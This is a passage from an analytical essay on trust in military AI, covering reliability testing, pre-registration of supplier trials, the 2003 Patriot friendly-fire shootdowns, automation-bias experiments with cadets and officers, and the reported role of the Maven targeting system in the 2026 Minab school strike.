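A system that fails in 1 per cent of uses has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 trials without a failure. If a system passes all 300, testers can therefore rule out failure rates above about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. They cannot conclude that it never fails, because a system that fails once in 200 uses would still pass all 300 trials about 22 per cent of the time.

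If a system completes a test without failing, the highest failure rate that the test cannot rule out is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. Ruling out rates above one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and ruling out rates above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. A single failure in 300 trials raises the limit from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent. To show that software flags fewer than 0.09 per cent of harmless objects, as in the earlier example, testers would need to run it on more than 3,300 harmless objects without a false alarm.

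The calculation assumes the trials are independent. Three hundred pictures of the same ten trucks are closer to ten trials, and ten trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 26 per cent. The result also covers only the mix of conditions tested. If 30 of the 300 trials took place at dusk, the failure rate at dusk could still be nearly 10 per cent. An army can spread its trials over many conditions and learn a little about each, or concentrate them on a few and restrict the system to those.

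Retraining a classifier to recognise a new launcher can also change how it labels old ones, so the results of the 300 trials may not hold for the updated version. Repeating all the trials may take weeks, and software such as the Pentagon's Maven targeting system changes during its service life. Automated tests on stored images can catch many new errors quickly, but they do not cover conditions that nobody has recorded. They also do not show how operators will respond to the new version. An operator trust assessment of the kind Plummer proposes would not show this either if it recorded only whether users liked the new version.

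### Registering trials in advance

Test results can also mislead when a supplier reports only the best ones. Suppose a contract requires 85 per cent accuracy, and a supplier's software has a true accuracy of 80 per cent. On a test of 100 images, it has about a 13 per cent chance of reaching the target by luck. If the supplier tests ten equally good versions, each on a fresh set of 100 images, the chance that at least one reaches the target is about 75 per cent. A buyer who sees only the successful test cannot tell that it was one of ten.

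Janssens and Middeldorp (2026), in *Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing*, propose that suppliers of machine learning for defences against drones register their research design in advance, along with later updates. They call the manipulation of performance figures probability hacking. They argue that a commander cannot review the software's conclusions in real time and so has to trust them "blindly", and that this trust is justified only if the software's buyers could examine how its developers had trained and tested it.

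They illustrate this with two invented cases. In one, a start-up wins a contract to protect public events with a radar system that performs well in both towns and countryside. The start-up does not mention that all its training data came from fixed-wing drones. Attackers use a drone with rotors, which the system fails to detect. In the other, a military buyer demands 85 per cent accuracy. The manufacturer trains the software only on data from clear, dry weather, and an employee manipulates the figures to reach the target. The manufacturer then refuses to disclose its research design, citing trade secrets. During a hailstorm the radar triggers too early, the commander trusts it, and the enemy destroys the base.

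Registration would have exposed the narrow data in both cases if someone had read the entry and seen why it mattered. It would also show how many versions a supplier had tried. It would be less effective against an employee who falsified results, so the buyer would still need to run its own tests on data the supplier had never seen. An enemy could learn from a public register which conditions a system had not been tested in, which is a reason to keep military entries classified. Janssens and Middeldorp argue well for registration, but their examples are invented and so cannot show how often such manipulation happens or how much registration would reduce it.

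Their proposal would also help investigators decide who is to blame. Santoro argues that responsibility should extend to engineers, procurement officers and senior leaders, and that military law already distinguishes between honest mistakes, negligence and deliberate wrongdoing. An engineer who followed the required procedures in good faith would bear a different responsibility from one who ignored known faults. Investigators can tell the two apart only if they can find out what the engineer knew and when. A dated record of the trials would provide some of this evidence, and could keep a commander from being blamed for a fault that began in the supplier's data.

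### Plans and judgements of intent

All these methods assume that someone can eventually say whether an output was right. In *From Reliability to Fit* (2026), Anthony Pfaff of the US Army War College argues that this holds for only some military AI. Pfaff considers reliability a reasonable basis for trusting software that identifies enemy vehicles, because people can check the vehicle and retrain the model if it was wrong. Reliability is much less useful for judging software that writes plans or assesses what an enemy intends, because the best available plan may still fail and a bad one may succeed by luck.

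Pfaff borrows a distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A puzzle has a right answer that more data and computing power can help find, while a mystery has no objectively correct solution. Working out whether the truck is a launcher is a puzzle, but deciding how to respond to the enemy's next move may be a mystery. Nobody can run 300 trials of a campaign that will happen once, and there is no agreed count of right and wrong plans from which to calculate an error rate.

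He proposes that armed forces also assess "cognitive fit", meaning how well the people, software, data and procedures together suit the environment they work in. It has three parts:

- Representational fit is whether the system picks up the relevant information and presents it clearly, without overloading people.
- Inferential fit is whether people and software together produce plausible explanations that suit the situation and can guide action.
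- Adaptive fit is whether those explanations lead to timely decisions, and whether the results lead people to revise their view.

*Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026) gives an example in which software detects that armoured vehicles in a valley are too spread out for a defence but too irregularly placed for an attack. The staff suggest that the formation is a feint or is protecting something valuable, such as air defences. They search for radio signals and supply movements that would support either explanation, and the software updates its analysis as evidence arrives. A reliability test could show how well the software locates vehicles. An assessment of fit would also examine whether the staff considered both explanations and revised their view as the evidence changed.

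The objection is sound for whole plans, but reliability tests can cover more predictions than Pfaff's distinction suggests. Many forecasts about an enemy can be checked after a few days, such as whether a battalion will cross a river by Friday. Testers can compare the software's stated probabilities with the results, as they would when it labels objects as trucks. Plans also contain claims that staff can check separately, including travel times, fuel needs and the weight a bridge can carry. Testing these parts would catch some bad plans before anyone had to judge the whole plan.

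It is harder to set a pass mark for fit. Commanders and staff are supposed to reassess it in each decision cycle, which works best when the results are quick and clear. A staff planning a single large offensive may get only one cycle. The people judging whether an explanation is plausible may also have become attached to it, as the crew of the *Vincennes* became attached to the belief that they were tracking an F-14. Exercises could help if the organisers know what the enemy side intends and record when the staff abandon a wrong explanation.

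Pfaff presents fit as a complement to reliability, so an army that adopted it would still need its 300 trials of the vehicle detector. It would also have to test the headquarters that uses the software, and repeat that test whenever the staff or the software changed.

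## What training, workload and command pressure do to trust

Pfaff wants armies to test each headquarters together with its software, because the same program can lead to good decisions in one unit and bad ones in another. Training, workload and pressure from superiors can all cause such differences. The best-documented military example involves the Patriot, an American air-defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

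### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it launches an interceptor only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it launches unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, a US Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot, thinks the mode suited Safeguard but not Patriot. It operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and the software is more likely to mistake one object for another.

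When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, however, crews needed it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for people to control each step of an interception. There were stories of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no shootdowns, and Hawley believes this success made the Army complacent. In 1992 he wrote a paper on the dangers of automated air defence and urged the officials who developed the system and its training to be cautious, but they took no notice.

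Late on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The rules allowed Patriot crews to fire at such missiles in self-defence, and the crew fired, killing both airmen. According to Aviation Week's *Aerospace Daily & Defense Report*, US Central Command blamed the Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, and found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures. The Register's (2004) account of the British findings also mentioned the identification failure, but described the background as "inexperienced US troops, heavily reliant on technology to make decisions".

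Commanders then wanted a second look before any launch, so they ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby but left the software in automatic mode. Later, radar interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. As soon as a launcher was ready, the system fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed the pilot.

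The standby order was an organisational fix for a design problem, and it worked only if everyone remembered which mode the software was in. If the software had required separate consent to fire, making the system "ready" would not have been enough for it to fire.

### What the investigators concluded

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, found three main shortfalls. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly. Air-defence units shared so little information that a battery could be "very much alone". And Patriot operated largely automatically, with crews trained to trust its software, an approach better suited to a heavy missile attack than to the war they were in.

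In 30 days, Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. A system that reported one false missile for every 20,000 friendly flights would seem extremely accurate, but it would still report about two false missiles alongside the nine real ones. Crews who had learned to expect missiles would have little reason to question either false report.

The automation also did much of what the Army bought it to do. The board judged eight of the nine engagements with enemy missiles successful and the ninth probably so, and none of those enemy missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The board recommended giving operators more control, which it said would require changing software, displays and training together.

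Hawley puts more of the blame on the Army as an organisation. After 1991 it used less experienced Patriot crews and trained them less. Its own board of inquiry later criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking. Patriot officers had trained mainly for ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had atrophied, according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever its official mode.

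The board of inquiry recommended formally reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the interceptor after launch. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do, and their commanders had encouraged the same confidence in the system. If he is right, the term "automation bias" is misleading here, because it suggests a mental slip by the operators when they were acting on the Army's own belief about its equipment.

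After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. They now needed permission for each engagement, and ballistic missiles often leave too little time to get it. The order moved the units from misuse of the system to something close to disuse. Patriot did not fire again in that war, and luckily no more missiles came.

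### The comparison with Aegis

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis, the combat system on many of its warships. According to CSET's summary, the main lesson is that organisations can use the same technologies differently, depending on their doctrine, training and certification, and that these choices can build in automation bias. Efforts to reduce the bias can succeed, but mishaps remain possible.

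Differences in design and mission make it hard to say how much of the contrast is due to culture. An Aegis captain can decide in advance how much the system may do on its own against particular kinds of threat. By Hawley's account, Patriot's automatic mode was mostly all or nothing and gave operators few points at which to influence an engagement, so even a crew with the Navy's habits would not have had an Aegis captain's options. In 2003 Patriot batteries were also guarding against ballistic missiles under some of the busiest airspace in the world, which gave them far more chances to shoot down friendly aircraft than a ship usually has in the open sea.

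The Navy's record also includes the *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an airliner that Aegis had tracked correctly. In December 2024, a month after CSET published the comparison, the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both aviators survived. CSET's comparison supports the claim that an organisation's choices affect how crews rely on automation. But it covers only two systems, which differ in several ways, so it cannot show how large that effect is.

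### Cadets and civilians

In a 2022 experiment that gave everyone the same display, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received advice, described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers found that people with the least background in AI were slightly averse to the algorithm, while people with a little more tended to rely on it too much. The bias levelled off among those who knew the most.

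In May 2025 Horowitz, Kahn and Laura Resnick Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* compares the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained for the task (high confidence) or as still being tested and trained (low confidence).

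| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Rejected right AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Changed answer after high-confidence advice | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Changed answer after low-confidence advice | 11.4% | 4.6% |

The second and third rows cover the easier rounds, in which people could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Judging by the number of rounds, the percentages are probably shares of all such rounds with AI advice, including rounds where only the opposite error was possible. When the advice was wrong, the adjusted rates of following it were 18.2 per cent for civilians and 8.3 per cent for cadets, which is still a large difference.

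The figures for rejecting correct advice seem to include many people who agreed with the AI from the start. The study counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer to match it. If about half of the cadets' 516 rounds had correct advice, the 229 recorded rejections would mean that they refused it almost nine times in ten. But even someone guessing would have agreed with correct advice about half the time before seeing it, and so would have had no answer to change. The similar percentages for cadets and civilians are therefore weak evidence that the two groups were equally averse to the AI.

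### Whether display cues need trained users

Both groups saw the same labels, but only the cadets clearly responded to them. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was labelled as extensively tested, and they treated the AI and the human analyst much the same. The young civilians' behaviour barely changed with the label. If training explains the difference, an army may get little benefit from buying a better confidence display unless it also trains its analysts.

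Untrained people do not always ignore confidence labels, since people in the full sample of 9,000 responded more to high-confidence advice. The researchers also varied the label independently of whether the advice was right, so paying attention to it could not have made anyone's answers more accurate. The result therefore shows only that cadets were willing to use a cue that should be informative in service. If a supplier exaggerated how well it had tested its software, people who paid attention to the label would be easier to mislead than people who ignored it, so training of this kind makes the quality of the display more important.

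The experiment also cannot show that training caused the difference. West Point selects its students, so attendance was not random, and fewer than half of the cadets contacted completed the survey. The cadets were much better at recognising aircraft. The civilians' practice score of 52 per cent was close to guessing, since there were only two possible answers, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The gap in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but that adjustment may not capture every effect of being good at the task. The researchers' measure of background in AI did not predict the bias, which counts against the idea that lessons about AI explain the result.

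The civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time many more people had used AI. The researchers argue that this matters little because the aircraft task had not changed. That is reasonable for the task, but less so for people's expectations of an AI adviser, which may have changed. The cadets also had no commander waiting for an answer, so the experiment provides little evidence of whether they would remain cautious under that pressure.

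The cadets and civilians scored almost the same for trust in AI, at 0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. A questionnaire alone would not have revealed the difference in their behaviour.

### What officers say would earn their trust

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Paul Lushenko (2026) of the US Army War College studied officers later in their careers. He surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 using a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies several features of an imaginary system to estimate how much each one affects people's ratings. In an article for the Modern War Institute, he reports that each officer rated nine scenarios in a hypothetical war and that he received nearly 100 usable responses.

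Officers trusted AI more when it had a non-lethal use such as gathering intelligence, when people supervised it, and when it rarely misidentified targets. One officer wanted precision above 95 per cent from any strike system for which no human could be held accountable. The officers also rated systems more highly if they protected civilians and friendly troops, contributed to the mission, or were under international oversight. Telling them that China or Russia was adopting similar technology did not cancel out the effect of weak oversight.

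In a follow-up survey, nearly 500 trainee officers at American universities trusted AI more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to work with less accurate systems, especially when those systems contributed most to the mission. This seems to conflict with the West Point result, but the West Point cadets had to act on individual pieces of advice, while Lushenko's trainees rated imaginary systems.

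Engineers can build several of the features that mattered to officers, including precision and human supervision. But Lushenko varied the systems and their oversight, not the officers' units or commanders, so his experiment could not have detected even a large effect of command climate. He also notes that leaders set norms that shape how subordinates adopt AI, and that people may trust a system because they have watched others use it. An officer who rates a system low in a private survey may therefore still use it if the rest of the staff does. The officers were a convenience sample, which limits how far the findings apply to the wider force.

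### The US Air Force's debate in 2026

The US Air Force is introducing AI agents. In *Will airmen trust AI?*, Tucker (2026) reported in September that making leaders and operators comfortable with the agents would take new doctrine, training and permissions. The Air Force had already published a doctrine note on AI in April 2025 (JBSA News, *Air Force releases new doctrine note on artificial intelligence*, 2025).

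Permissions are the part of this list that engineers can enforce. If an agent is allowed to draft orders but not send them, the software can block it from sending any, whatever the crew thinks of the agent. Doctrine can specify when a commander should grant wider permissions, but the commander decides whether to grant them in a crisis.

The Air Force plans to give every airman a basic knowledge of AI, though Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CMSAF* found no clear start date. A report by the research organisation RAND recommends certificates that people can build up over a career, and treats AI skills as a matter of readiness for war (described in Stassis (2026), *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields*). If Horowitz and Kahn's pattern holds for airmen, a little knowledge from basic courses could move some of them from mild suspicion of AI to relying on it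 too much. Hawley recommends a different kind of training, in which crews practise on "tough cases" with the system they will use and learn from experience when it fails.

Former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall has said that simulations and exercises will be key to trust between operators and collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly alongside piloted fighters (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). Days earlier, he had compared machines with human operators and favoured the machines (Stassis, 2026, *'Let the AI do it'*). The two views are compatible if crews use exercises to find out which jobs the AI does better. But Hawley warns that simulators have trouble reproducing extreme situations, which are when a crew most needs to step in.

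Suppliers have their own interest in the debate. In *‘It’s not science fiction’*, Barrett (2026) reports that Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the counter-drone company Epirus, said at a conference panel that trust was crucial when a crew had only seconds to respond to a mass of drones. He wants people to start in the loop and eventually move outside it. Hawley agrees that a large attack can overwhelm operators who insist on controlling every shot, so training that only taught doubt would be dangerous. But Hiatt describes trust as what lets an airman push the button, and "comfortable" has a similar meaning. Neither covers whether the airman would also know when not to push it.

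### How pressure changes reliance on the same screen

Besides training its operators, an organisation decides how many alerts they handle, how many targets they have to produce and what happens to them after a mistake. Each of these decisions can affect what the analyst does with a launcher alert, even if engineers don't change the display.

Suppose an analyst receives 60 alerts an hour, of which six are wrong. A proper check takes 45 seconds and catches a wrong alert 80 per cent of the time. The analyst has time to check everything, and about one wrong alert an hour gets through. Then a colleague is transferred and the analyst has to cover both screens, with 120 alerts an hour. The analyst can check only 80 of them, so the other 40 go through unchecked. Of the 12 wrong alerts, the analyst now catches between six and seven and passes on between five and six, more than four times as many as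 before.

A record of these decisions would look like growing automation bias. A manager might send the analyst on a course about it, but hiring another person would work better. Staffing is also an issue in the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

Having too little to do causes a different problem. Major General Michael Vane, whose command at Fort Bliss was responsible for Patriot training, asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Military Times opinion article *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) returns to Bainbridge's problem of fading attention and lost skills, and calls a job consisting only of approving a machine's actions a design failure. Staffing is partly at fault too, since commanders can rotate people between tasks or give them some cases to work through without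 the software.

**Quotas.** Suppose the software flags 40 trucks in a day and gives a perfectly accurate probability that each is a launcher. Ten are at 90 per cent, ten at 70 and twenty at 40. An analyst who passes on only the first ten will be wrong about one of them on average. If headquarters demands 20 targets, the analyst has to include the second ten, and the expected number of errors rises to four. A demand for 30 raises it to ten. The analyst can read every figure correctly and still be unable to act on it. The Israeli officer B. described this kind of pressure in Gaza.

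**Fear of blame.** The formula for deciding when to attack also works for an analyst protecting a career. Let *B*₁ be the blame for passing on a wrong alert and *B*₂ the blame for stopping a right one. An analyst who cares only about blame will pass the alert on if the probability that it is right is above

*B*₁ ÷ (*B*₁ + *B*₂)

An army that considers a wrongful strike nine times as bad as a missed launcher wants analysts to pass on a software label only if it is at least 90 per cent likely to be correct. If the commander is equally angry about either mistake, the analyst's threshold is 50 per cent. If the analyst can also put half the blame for a wrong alert on the software, the threshold falls to 33 per cent. The analyst will then pass on a label marked 60 per cent, although the army's values require 90 per cent.

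Blame can also have the opposite effect. A tactical director who has seen a colleague reprimanded for shooting down a friendly aircraft may hesitate over a real missile. Lushenko points out that senior leaders also risk penalties, from censure to removal, if they follow a machine's advice into a failed war. The formula exaggerates the effect, because real analysts also care about the people on the road. But it shows why an accurate display cannot by itself produce the decisions an army wants when the army's rewards and punishments favour different ones.

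### Whether an army can rely on its culture

If pressure can undermine good design, an army might try to build a culture where operators question the software and commanders protect those who do. The Patriot's history gives some reason to think this is possible. After 2003 the Army accepted that the system is not always right, added oversight to decisions to fire, and began teaching crews how to question the system's classifications. Trainees practised handling incidents like the two shootdowns.

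Maintaining such habits is harder. In 2017 Hawley reported that training had not become much longer and that crews still changed jobs before they were truly proficient. Suppose an operator needs 12 months to learn in which situations a system fails, and stays in the job for 18. The army then has a proficient operator for only a third of each posting. Extending postings to three years would raise this to two-thirds without changing the course or the equipment, but it would disrupt the careers that the army's personnel system manages. CSET's *Honchoing AI in the Air Force* similarly argues that the service's success with AI will depend on how well it places, empowers and keeps skilled people.

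An organisation's culture can also lead crews to trust a system too much. Patriot crews before 2003 shared an unquestioning trust in their system. The Army kept this attitude despite the near misses of 1991, Hawley's paper and later tests in which some of the same kinds of incident occurred. An institution that ignores bad news will fail to fix its technology as well as its training. The Defense Science Board noted that the identification system had performed badly in many exercises, and was puzzled that this had never led to a proper repair.

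A culture is also harder to inspect than a display. An army can count courses and certificates, but Patriot units had those in 2003, when crews qualified for duty by passing drills. Exercises with unexpected faults are a better test. The faults need to be unexpected because a crew that has practised questioning one false missile may have learned to recognise only that one. According to Hawley, Patriot crews still made errors like those of 2003 in tests of new software, particularly when events did not follow the script.

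Some organisations maintain what Hawley calls "intelligent wariness" for long periods. He cites air traffic control, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks, which researchers call high-reliability organisations. Their people expect failures and look for small signs of them. But Hawley says several of them had to develop subcultures that put them at odds with their parent organisations. He did not think Patriot units met the standard, and he had come to doubt whether any amount of training makes people reliable supervisors of a nearly autonomous weapon.

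## The Minab school strike and a false report about a Chinese ship

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab while parents were arriving to take their children home. The building had previously been part of a naval base. The Americans who planned the first day of the war had much longer to judge this fixed building than Patriot crews had to judge an aircraft, which was minutes at most.

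### What is established about the strike

The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. Eight munitions experts cited in The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* said a video appeared to show a Tomahawk, a US Navy cruise missile, hitting a building near the school. Neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks. Admiral Brad Cooper heads US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the American campaign. He conceded in May that the Pentagon's inquiry "correlated" the strike with an American missile, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). The US government has not directly accepted responsibility.

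In September a fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council reported reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission considered the school building the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile aimed at the Revolutionary Guard compound nearby. The building could still have been targeted without anyone knowing it was a school. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes the mission's finding of "recklessness", which concerned the failure to verify what the building was. The White House rejected the mission's report.

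The death toll is uncertain. The mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, while Minab's prosecutor put the total at 156. Iranian state media gave 168 in one report and at least 175 in another. AP notes that there has been no final accounting.

The Pentagon opened its inquiry in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not published them by 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg had reported a week earlier that senior officials planned to delay publication until after the November midterm elections. Most of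 what the public knows about the causes therefore comes from unnamed officials.

### How the school stayed on the target list

Satellite images show that a wall had separated the school from the base since 2015 and that the school had its own entrances by early 2016. A play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017. These facts come from the *Post*'s analysis with outside experts and do not depend on anonymous sources.

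An intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation described in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. Bloomberg's sources gave a similar account.

The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in changes. An automated replacement is years behind schedule. Each location in MIDB has a number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry current. One person familiar with the process told the *Post* that the Minab entry was probably the job of either CENTCOM's intelligence staff or the Defense Intelligence Agency, but was not sure which.

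The Decoder also reports that people reviewed the building several times without anyone updating the database, and that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old. If an officer looks at the same old picture and confirms the entry, a display that shows the date of the last review will make the information look recent. The display has to show the date of the evidence to be useful.

Accounts differ on what planners thought they were attacking. One of the *Post*'s sources said the file listed the building as a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot in the same area. Bloomberg's sources said military records still labelled it a Revolutionary Guard facility. In all these versions the building was misidentified, but an outdated label would need a different remedy from a confusion between two nearby buildings.

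### Whether Maven recommended the school

The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines surveillance, sensor data, logistics and intelligence for commanders. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* traces it to Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Before the war, the system suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to the *Post*. It also includes Anthropic's language model Claude, which scans and summarises documents. It is unclear what part, if any, Claude played in choosing the school.

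People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that Maven included the school among the sites it recommended for the first day. The Pentagon has not confirmed this. But in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, published in March, Albergotti (2026) cited sources, including former military officials, who blamed the people who had built the target lists over many years. They thought the compound had probably been on a list long before the war, and that AI might have prevented the mistake, since even an internet search would have found the school.

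The two accounts are largely compatible. People left a wrong entry in the database, and Maven may have passed it on as a recommendation. Bloomberg's report is better evidence of Maven's role, because it came six months later and its sources included people who had worked on the review. But it does not show that the strike would have been avoided without Maven, since planners working by hand would have started from the same entry, though they might have attacked fewer sites that day or spent longer on each. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI can amplify an intelligence failure it did not create.

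Bloomberg's sources also said that some CENTCOM staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that some had expected the software to flag the outdated intelligence on Minab, but it did not. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies." Erfan's headline overstates the findings, which, as reported, list reliance on AI alongside old intelligence and staff cuts.

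If these accounts are right, the staff misunderstood what Maven was for. They may have judged accurately how well it merged data and ranked sites, but they also trusted it to do something its supplier says was not its job. A note beside each target reading "age of evidence not checked" might have corrected this misunderstanding, whereas a confidence figure would not have.

Articles about the strike sometimes cite Maven's accuracy at recognising objects. Air Force Times gives Pentagon figures, published in 2024, of roughly 60 per cent for Maven and 84 per cent for human analysts. These figures have little bearing on Minab, where the question was what a known building was used for, because even a perfect object detector would only have confirmed that a building was there.

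### The first day and human approval

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Reviewers had more time than that for each target, because they could work in parallel and many targets had been on file for years, but the total workload put them under pressure. If a proper check takes 45 minutes, 1,000 targets need 750 hours of work, or 25 hours each for a team of 30. According to Bloomberg's sources, staff used Maven to build and vet target lists in minutes, a job that had taken hours in earlier conflicts.

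The Pentagon had also cut the staff who might have asked about schools. According to Erfan's summary of the Bloomberg investigation, CENTCOM's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site. At 45 minutes per target, one specialist would need about 94 eight-hour days to review 1,000 sites, while ten would need between nine and ten days. ProPublica reported that the year before, Trump administration officials had sidelined a wider plan to reduce civilian deaths.

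Several people could normally have stopped the strike. A former senior defence official told the *Post* that lawyers review targets and a three-star commander usually approves them. It is unclear who approved this one. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Analysts can also check the intelligence behind a target, which is called target vetting, but this is optional and it is unclear whether anyone asked for it.

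The separate approval step therefore gave the military an override, but nobody seems to have had a reason to use it. Albergotti's sources said that reviewers who did not compare new satellite images with old ones would have had little cause to doubt the target. More time with the same file might not have helped. "Automation bias" may also not be the right diagnosis, because the reviewers may have had nothing in front of them that contradicted the recommendation.

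### Which causes design could have addressed

| Reported cause | Type | Design feature that might have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| The database still listed a military site | Data | An age limit on the evidence for each target |
| The 2019 note was in an unconnected tool | Data | Automatic display of every note about the same location |
| Staff expected a warning that Maven did not give | Interface | A list of the checks the software has not made |
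| Target vetting was optional | Procedure | A block on any target without a logged check |
| No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site | Staffing | The same block, if there are specialists to do the check |
| Commanders wanted a very large attack at once | Command pressure | A limit on targets per reviewer, which commanders could lift |

The first two features are the most convincing. A rule that blocked any target whose newest evidence was more than a year old would have stopped a strike based on seven-year-old images. It would also have delayed many legitimate strikes until someone obtained a new image. If 300 of 1,000 entries were too old and each took ten minutes to recheck, the rule would add 50 hours of work, which is little for an attack planned over weeks. Showing the 2019 note beside the target would have taken less work and given the reviewer a specific reason to stop.

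The block on unvetted targets is less certain to have worked. If analysts vetted the site but relied on the old images, requiring vetting would have made no difference.

The features in the last two rows depend on decisions that engineers do not make. Software can block a target's release until a civilian-harm specialist signs off, but with one specialist and 1,000 targets, a commander would have to delay the attack, hire more people or turn off the requirement. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. Better software does not fill those posts, though it might reduce the number needed.

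### What changed afterwards

Bloomberg reported in September that CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike. According to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, the software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military has added more open sources, which can show civilian activity around a site, and tightened its procedures for reviewing and updating targets before a strike.

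These changes directly address the reported failures and could save much work. Suppose a list of 1,000 targets contains ten that are now civilian sites. If the software flags eight of the ten and 5 per cent of the other 990, analysts would examine about 58 sites. At 45 minutes each, that would take about 44 hours, compared with 750 hours for the full list.

The other two civilian sites would still be on the list, and analysts might now look at them less carefully because the software had raised no flag. Let *d* be the share of wrong targets that the software catches, *r* the share that reviewers caught before the change, and *s* the share of the remaining ones that they catch after it. The change reduces the number of mistaken strikes only if

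(1 − *d*) × (1 − *s*) < 1 − *r*

If reviewers used to catch half the wrong targets and now catch only a tenth of those the software doesn't flag, the software has to catch more than 44 per cent for the change to help. Out of every ten wrong targets, five used to remain after review. With software that catches 80 per cent, 1.8 would remain on average, and with software that catches 40 per cent, 5.4 would. An army needs to test the software and its reviewers together to find out whether the change helps.

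Maven also cannot correct the authoritative database. If it flags a school and an analyst removes the site from that day's list, the old entry stays in the database until someone changes it, and a planner using another tool may find the same "military facility" a month later. A better rule would require whoever resolves a flag to send a correction to the agency responsible for the entry, and would keep the target blocked until the agency replies.

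Open sources can mislead. A village school may have no website or map listing, so finding nothing online is weak evidence that a building is military. An enemy could also create a false listing for a school to protect a barracks. These are good reasons for the software to send doubtful sites to a person instead of deleting them, and the Pentagon says it does this. Officials stress that Maven neither selects nor removes targets by itself. The new checks therefore depend on reviewers having time to follow them up.

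### A false report about a Chinese ship

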